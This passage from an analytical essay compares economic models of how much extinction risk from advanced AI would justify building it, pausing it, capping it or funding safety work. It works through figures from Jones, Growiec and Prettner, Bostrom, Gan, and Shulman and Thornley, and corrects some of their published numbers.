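Growiec and Prettner ask almost the same question as Jones. In their model, AI that can do all economically valuable work takes over society's main decisions. If its goals are compatible with human flourishing, growth rises from 1.75% a year to as much as 40%; if they are not, everyone dies at once. With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, Growiec and Prettner find that the highest tolerable risk is 45% at a risk aversion of 1, 0.28% at 1.5 and about 0.001% at 2. (One passage in the April 2026 version has 0.0028% for the middle case. This is a slip, since the table has 0.0028 as a proportion, and the paper's discussion has 0.28%.)

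At a risk aversion of 2, their cutoff is thousands of times lower than Jones's, although they assume much faster growth. The difference comes from how they value being alive. They measure consumption as a multiple of the subsistence level and set utility to zero at that level, so life at bare subsistence is no better than death. They have no separate constant like Jones's ū to match the value of a statistical life, so the value of a year of life depends on how far above subsistence people are today.

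Growiec and Prettner describe the starting point only as today's consumption and give no figure, but a starting value of about 47,000 reproduces all three cutoffs. With that value and a risk aversion of 2, a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, that is nearly $1.9 billion for one year of life.

The number resembles average American consumption in dollars, which the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, in *Real personal consumption expenditures per capita* (2024), put at $46,576. Growiec and Prettner may have entered a dollar amount directly, which would make the subsistence level $1 a year. This is a guess, but the implied value of life follows from their table either way.

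With such a high starting point, people already have 99.998% of the maximum possible utility, so growth can add almost nothing. In Jones's model they have six-sevenths of the maximum. The last column of the table below shows the results of Growiec and Prettner's calculation with the same growth and discount rates, but with a year of life worth 6 years of consumption.

| Relative risk aversion | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Published cutoff | Cutoff if a year of life is worth 6 |
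|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

Nearly all of the disagreement comes from the value placed on life. With a less extreme subsistence level of $500 a year, the cutoffs would be about 6% at a risk aversion of 1.5 and 0.6% at 2. Growiec and Prettner conclude that, with realistic risk aversion, a planner acting for humanity would avoid building such AI unless it were almost completely safe. Their published figures support this only if a year of life is worth hundreds or thousands of years of consumption, far more than people's choices about small risks imply.

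They also solve for a date instead of a probability. If extinction is certain but delayed, building is still worthwhile at a risk aversion of 1.5 as long as humanity has at least 196 years first. This is equivalent to the 0.28% cutoff because, at a discount rate of 3%, everything after year 196 makes up about 0.28% of the value of the future. A reader who finds it absurd to give up all later generations for two centuries of faster growth is objecting to the discount rate.

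### Longer lives

The cutoffs so far assume that AI only makes people richer. If it also cut the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, Jones's cutoff for extinction risk would rise from 4.9% to 29% at a risk aversion of 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% at a risk aversion of 3. Extra years of life do not lose value as extra consumption does, and Jones describes them as being in the same units as extinction risk. Most of the increase does not depend on faster growth, since his formula gives a cutoff of about 26% if AI halves mortality and growth stays at 2%.

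The cutoff therefore depends heavily on a medical forecast. Halving mortality in Jones's model means doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and nobody knows whether AI would achieve that.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds a model from longer lives alone. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people now alive, and compares how long they can expect to live. Without superintelligence they have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence led to medicine that kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they could expect around 1,400 years. Building raises life expectancy if

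(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that everyone dies. The cutoff is 97%. If success brought only 20 more years, for a total of 60, it would be 33%. Bostrom also allows for better lives as well as longer ones. If each year after success were worth twice as much as a year now, the cutoffs would be 98.6% and 66.7%.

The 97% cutoff depends on valuing the thousandth extra year as highly as the first. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once, although in his simple model they would be indifferent to it. Discounting future years at 3% a year, with the death rates underlying his two life expectancies, also lowers the cutoff from 97% to 44%.

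Bostrom argues that high risks are often worth accepting from this point of view, but he does not offer 97% as a final verdict. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns, in a preface to its online version, that judging which timeline is best overall also requires considering important factors the paper leaves out. The biggest omission is people not yet born.

### Future generations

On an impersonal view, which also counts people who might exist later, extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. Jones's model includes future people but discounts them, and in it a 10% chance that everybody dies is equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He recognises that many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, which could justify lower cutoffs for acceptable risk.

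Reducing the discount rate gives future people more weight. Suppose that AI makes consumption infinite at once and has no effect on mortality. Let r be the discount rate and the death rate added together. At a risk aversion of 2, Jones's cutoff becomes

δ* = 1/7 × 1 / (1 + 0.02/r)

With r at 2%, this gives the 7.1% in the earlier table. The breakeven risk falls to 2.9% when r is 0.5%, to 0.7% when r is 0.1%, and to zero when r is zero. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would also raise consumption 55-fold in about 200 years, so AI only brings those gains forward. Extinction removes every later year too, and if those years are not discounted, no temporary gain can compensate for losing them.

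The argument requires utility to have a ceiling. Logarithmic utility has none, and the gap in utility between an economy growing at 30% a year and one growing at 1.75% keeps widening forever. In Growiec and Prettner's tables, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the cutoff from 45% to 88% at a risk aversion of 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility. At a risk aversion of 1.5, where utility has a ceiling, the same change lowers the cutoff from 0.28% to 0.08%.

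Jones finds an exception when AI lengthens lives. In one example, he reduces the discount rate until r is 0.55% without AI. If AI halves mortality, r falls to 0.05%, and the future with AI becomes about eleven times as valuable. The cutoff is then 91%, compared with 3.1% if AI doesn't affect mortality. It is this high partly because the birth rate stays fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. Jones therefore gives another example in which the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, which doubles the population. Somebody who cares about total welfare would then accept a risk of up to 50%.

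This exception depends on two assumptions that are open to doubt. The first is that births do not fall. If half as many people were born each year and each lived twice as long, the population would stay the same size and total welfare would not rise. The second is that mortality never improves without AI. If ordinary medical research would produce the same treatments in 300 years, AI would again be bringing forward a gain that was coming anyway, and the cutoff for an undiscounted future would return to zero.

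### Comparing the cutoffs with expert estimates

Growiec and Prettner collect estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. Most come from a list on the website of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. They are guesses made in interviews and essays, and there is no historical record to check them against. The table shows what each estimate would imply under three of the cutoffs.

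| Source of the estimate | Risk | Cutoff of 0.28% (Growiec and Prettner, risk aversion 1.5) | Cutoff of 4.9% (Jones, risk aversion 2) | Cutoff of 29% (Jones, with mortality halved) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Below 0.01% | Build | Build | Build |
| "Superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records | 0.38% | Do not build | Build | Build |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website, March 2026 | About 3% | Do not build | Build | Build |
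| Toby Ord, philosopher, 2020 | About 10% | Do not build | Do not build | Build |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | 20% | Do not build | Do not build | Build |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 50% | Do not build | Do not build | Do not build |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety writer | Above 95% | Do not build | Do not build | Do not build |

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, has put the risk at 10% to 25%, and Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, at 10% to 20%. Both ranges are above the cutoff based on economic growth alone and below the one that includes longer lives, so for these estimates the choice of cutoff matters more than the exact figure. With Bostrom's cutoff of 97%, building would be the better choice even at Hinton's estimate.

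These comparisons are rougher than they look, because a cutoff applies to the risk *if somebody builds the technology*, while many published estimates are for the chance of catastrophe by some date, which includes the possibility that nobody has built it by then. Somebody who expects a 10% risk this century, but thinks there is only an even chance that transformative AI arrives, should compare 20% with the cutoff. Growiec and Prettner show how much this can matter by splitting the superforecasters' 0.38% into stages. They assume a 20% chance that such AI arrives, which makes the risk given its arrival 1.9%, the same as Jones's cutoff at a risk aversion of 3. Growiec and Prettner chose this split themselves, and the superforecasters may have reasoned quite differently.

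The estimates also cover different outcomes. Some include a future in which humans survive but permanently lose control, which the models would have to value at zero to treat it like extinction. The Metaculus figure may also be too low because forecasters lose nothing by wrongly predicting survival, since nobody would be left to score them. Growiec and Prettner take this argument from a site that uses Metaculus forecasts.

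An all-or-nothing cutoff also depends on the risk being fixed. Jones observes that if safety research can reduce the risk, waiting may be better than building now or never building. He notes that calculations like his apply once the risk has stopped falling.

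## How much risk would justify a pause, a limit or safety spending

The choice between building advanced AI and never building it depends on the total risk. A pause, a cap on risk or a safety budget removes only part of that risk, so its breakeven point depends on how much risk it removes and what it sacrifices to do so. *AI pause can be the best course of action*, a 2024 forum post, argues that people debate the size of the risk of ruin when the key question is whether a pause would lower it. In its example, a five-year pause that cut the risk from 5% to 4% would clearly be good. Whether that is right depends on what the world would lose by waiting five years.

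### When waiting pays

Suppose that building now would end in catastrophe with probability P and otherwise produce a future worth V. Each year of waiting carries a chance m of losing that future for some other reason, while safety work cuts the remaining risk at a rate of k a year. Building now is worth (1 − P)V. Waiting for a short time t and then building is worth

(1 − mt) × (1 − P + kPt) × V

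Subtracting the first value from the second, and ignoring the tiny term in t², leaves a gain from waiting of

[kP − m(1 − P)] × tV

The first term is the risk that safety work removes. The second is the cost of delay, which matters only in the cases where building now would have succeeded. Waiting pays when the first is larger, which happens when

P > m / (m + k)

This breakeven probability is also a stopping rule. If P starts above it, people should wait until safety work has lowered P to that level, and then build.

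Bostrom uses a model of this kind in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, again counting only people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average, so m is 1/40, or 2.5% a year. If safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is 2.5/7.5, or 33%. His full formula also counts the value of the years people live while waiting, which lowers the threshold to 32%. The table applies the full formula to other rates of progress.

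| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Breakeven risk | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 9.8% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The longest waits come at moderate rates of progress. When progress is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, and when it is very fast, the work is soon finished.

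Discounting can raise or lower the threshold. With progress at 5% a year and a discount rate of 3%, Bostrom's formulas give a threshold of 23%, because the extra centuries of life people would gain count for less. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good as life now, the threshold would be 37%, because impatient people would mind the delay more. The threshold cannot exceed 52%, however good that life might be.

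The best time for a pause depends on when k, the rate of safety progress, is highest. Bostrom expects this to be just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. He therefore advises developing the system quickly and deploying it slowly. If safety progress were 50% a year at that stage, a 5% risk would be worth reducing further, but once progress slowed to 5% a year, it would be time to deploy. In most of his scenarios, the best pause at this stage lasts between a few months and a few years.

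He also considers safety tests, which work like a doctor's test before treatment. With tests, the best plan is to deploy early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, instead of setting a fixed date. The tests help only if developers are willing to act on the results.

The death rate, m, matters as much as the rate of progress. If new treatments developed without superintelligence cut m to 0.5% a year, the simple rule would give a threshold of 9% instead of 33%. Bostrom accepts that confidence in such treatments could justify waiting as long as 50 years. He does not estimate how likely they are, although his case for short delays depends on their not arriving soon.

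### Counting future people

The main objection to using Bostrom's thresholds to guide policy is that they omit the impersonal view, which he leaves for later work. In the example with progress at 5% a year, his rule favours building while there is still a 32% chance that everyone will die.

On the impersonal view, ordinary deaths during a delay do not destroy the future, so m should be the yearly chance that humanity loses its whole future while it waits, for example in a war or a pandemic. If m is 0.1% instead of 2.5% and progress is still 5%, the threshold falls from 33% to about 2%. The best wait would then be more than 60 years, starting from a risk of 50%.

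The 0.1% is an illustration, but published estimates of the other dangers are lower. Shulman and Thornley quote Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk over the next century in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, which are about 3% from engineered pandemics and 0.1% from nuclear war. Together these are about 0.03% a year, which would put the threshold at 0.6%.

The two views disagree about the five-year pause that cuts the risk from 5% to 4%, a relative reduction of about 4.5% a year. At Bostrom's death rate, 12% of the people now alive would die during the pause, while the risk would fall by one percentage point. If only their interests count, the threshold is 36%, so a pause at 5% is not worthwhile. On the impersonal view, with m at 0.1%, the threshold is 2.2%, so the pause is worthwhile.

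Some supporters of a much longer pause argue that the future is so large that even a long delay would forgo little of its value. Suppose that superintelligence has a 50% chance of going well if it arrives by 2034 and a 70% chance if it arrives in 2100, and that the delay forgoes 1% of the value of a good outcome. The expected value of waiting is 0.70 × 0.99, or 69% of the best possible future, compared with 50% for going ahead. The delay would break even if it raised the chance of success from 50% to about 50.5%.

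That margin is wide, but the argument depends on nothing else going wrong for 66 years. An additional annual risk of about 0.5% of losing the future would cancel the advantage. Ord's figures for war and pandemics are far lower than that, so the 20-point improvement is the weaker assumption. The only support given for it is the idea that more time helps.

### When a pause backfires

A badly run pause can raise m, lower k or both. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. The pause might become a permanent ban, or governments might enforce it with dangerous systems of control. Research might move into secret or military programmes, or to countries that take less care. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI capabilities could jump suddenly when development restarts.

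Modest failures of this kind raise the threshold a great deal. In the impersonal case with a threshold of 2%, if each year of the pause also carried a 1% chance of becoming permanent and losing the benefits for good, m would be 1.1% and the threshold 18%. If the pause instead slowed safety progress from 5% to 1% a year, the threshold would be 9%. If it stopped safety progress altogether, no level of risk would justify the pause.

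Bostrom thinks the least dangerous kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Such a pause may be very short, since he puts the present lead at a few months at most. An international ban could last longer, but it would need strict enforcement and would be harder to lift.

Asking for a pause too early also risks discrediting the idea. A reply to the 2024 forum post describes a scenario in which campaigns try to stop several new models in turn, and each model proves harmless. By the time a dangerous model appeared, the public would laugh at the idea of a pause. This is a reason to save the demand for a period of greater danger, but somebody would have to recognise that period in time.

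### A cap on monthly risk

A regulator could also let development continue but limit the risk it creates. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, sets out several proposals for slowing American developers. One would cap the existential risk that each leading company may create, for example at 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors.

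Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator could promise both such a cap and that no stage of development would arrive more than 12 months late. The deadline reflects the fear that a rival country would otherwise take the lead. The unknown to solve for is the productivity of safety research, because making the models safe enough would require a long delay if that research were unproductive.

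Gan takes most of the inputs from the AI Futures Project's worked example. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task. The chance that humans irreversibly lose control in that time is 75%. The cap is a total hazard rate of 0.0492 a month, or about 0.016 for each of three companies. Without any safety research, the final model would have a hazard rate 57 times the cap.

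Safety research therefore has to halve the danger 5.84 times. With every computer working on safety, each halving would take 2.94 months at the productivity Gan fits to the example, so the full reduction would take 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of permitted delay. Productivity must be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value. If it is lower, no rule can achieve the required reduction in danger without delaying more than 12 months.

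Reaching 0.57 may not be enough, because the company also needs computing power to develop the models. Gan shows that 0.69 is enough for one plan, in which the company spends the first year only on safety research and then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so work that would have taken half of the company's computers a year earlier now takes an eighth, leaving the rest for safety research. At a productivity of 0.69, this plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years and receive nothing for the first 30 months. Gan's results do not show whether both promises are possible between 0.57 and 0.69.

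Gan stresses that these figures are judgments. The fitted productivity means that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. It comes from the AI Futures Project's guess that strict safety rules would cut the 75% risk to about 40%. Nobody has measured the effect of safety research in these units, so a regulator could not directly tell whether the true productivity is above 0.69 or below 0.57.

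The total risk matters much less. Gan repeats the calculation with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, and both thresholds stay the same, partly because Gan tightens the cap in proportion as the risk falls. A fixed cap would be easier to meet at a lower total risk.

A monthly cap also allows more total risk than it may seem to. A hazard rate that stayed at Gan's cap for the full 30 months would give a 77% chance of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project's example of 1% a month would allow a 59% chance over the same period if three companies each ran at the limit. The plan described above has a much lower total risk only because its hazard rate stays far below the cap until near the end.

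Gan's model also contains a version of the stopping rule. A month's pause is justified if the share of future danger that safety research removes in that month, multiplied by the danger still ahead, exceeds the danger of keeping the present model in use. At the start of the scenario, the first quantity is about 50 times the second. By month 16, a pause is no longer justified because the model in use is already dangerous and the scenario is nearly over.

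This seems to contradict Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later. The disagreement depends on whether researchers need the stronger models to make progress. In Gan's scenario, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves from the beginning to month 9 if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of what researchers learn early stops being useful. If research achieves nothing, a rule that simply slows development raises the chance of catastrophe, in one case by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models are in use for longer.

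### Spending on safety

A safety budget has the same breakeven formula as a regulation, C/(eL). In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) applies this idea to a whole economy. He assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much of national income to spend on making it safer.

Let δ be the chance of extinction without any spending, and φ the share of it that money could ever remove. Spending a full year's national income would eliminate a fraction ξ of that removable part. The danger arrives after T years, and a person's remaining life will then be worth W years of consumption. If people spend a small share s of their income every year until then, they remove about ξTs of the removable risk, which is worth ξTs × φδW. Jones compares this with a cost of s, so spending pays when

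ξT × φδW > 1

Jones's main case sets ξ and φ to one half, T to 10 years and W to about 120, based on a value of a statistical life of $10 million. These inputs imply a breakeven risk of 1/300, or 0.33%. If spending were one-fifth as effective, the breakeven risk would be 1.7%. Jones assumes a risk of 1% and finds that the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year.

He then runs 10 million simulations, with the risk anywhere from 0% to 2% and wide ranges for the other inputs. The best budget averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in 33.1% of the runs, mostly those where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. All of these results leave out future generations.

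The January 2025 version of the model, however, appears to overstate the case for spending by a factor of about ten. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years uses up 1.58 years' income. By Jones's own figures, removing *all* of the removable risk would be worth only 0.6 years' income. The discrepancy arises because the cost of the programme is s a year for T years, or sT, while the condition counts it as s. With the full cost included, T cancels out and spending pays when

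ξ × φδW > 1

The breakeven risk is then 3.3%, or 17% if spending is five times less effective. Jones's formula for small budgets is approximate, and the exact values are 0.24% rather than 0.33%, and 2.4% rather than 3.3%. On these assumptions, a 1% risk would no longer justify any spending, and the best budget would be zero in most of the simulations.

Large safety budgets can still be worthwhile if the risk is higher. Jones's published spending levels for risks of 0.5% and 1% are 8.3% and 15.8% of GDP. After the correction, those levels apply to risks of 5% and 10%, which are the median estimates in a survey of AI researchers he cites, depending on how the question was worded. Giving weight to as many future people as are alive today triples the value at stake in his model, which would lower the corrected threshold from 3.3% to 1.1%.

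Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about a much smaller budget, using the ordinary methods of US agencies. They propose measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge that these measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, and with a high discount rate of 7% a year, the benefit is $646 billion. About $517 billion of this goes to Americans already alive.

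The measures therefore break even if they reduce the risk by 0.06 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley think the measures would more likely achieve a reduction of 0.5 points, but they offer little support even for 0.1 points beyond saying that it is plausible. They are also much more optimistic than Jones about how much risk spending can remove. By their figures, $400 billion would remove about 5% of the total risk, compared with about 0.5% in Jones's main case. If Jones's assumption were right, their programme would not break even.

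They avoid basing their case on future generations because they think that argument would justify too much. If losing all future people is overwhelmingly bad, governments should impose extreme sacrifices on the present public for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept that. Under a budget that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, people pay roughly what the added safety is worth to them.

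Most of the $400 billion is for pandemics. Research on AI safety and governance accounts for at most $10 billion, which would break even if it lowered the chance of catastrophe over the decade by 1 in 65,000. If that research removed 1% of the risk from AI, it would be worth funding as long as the risk was above 0.15% for the decade. If it removed only 0.1%, the threshold would be 1.5%, above the roughly 1% a decade implied by Ord's estimate of 10% over the century.
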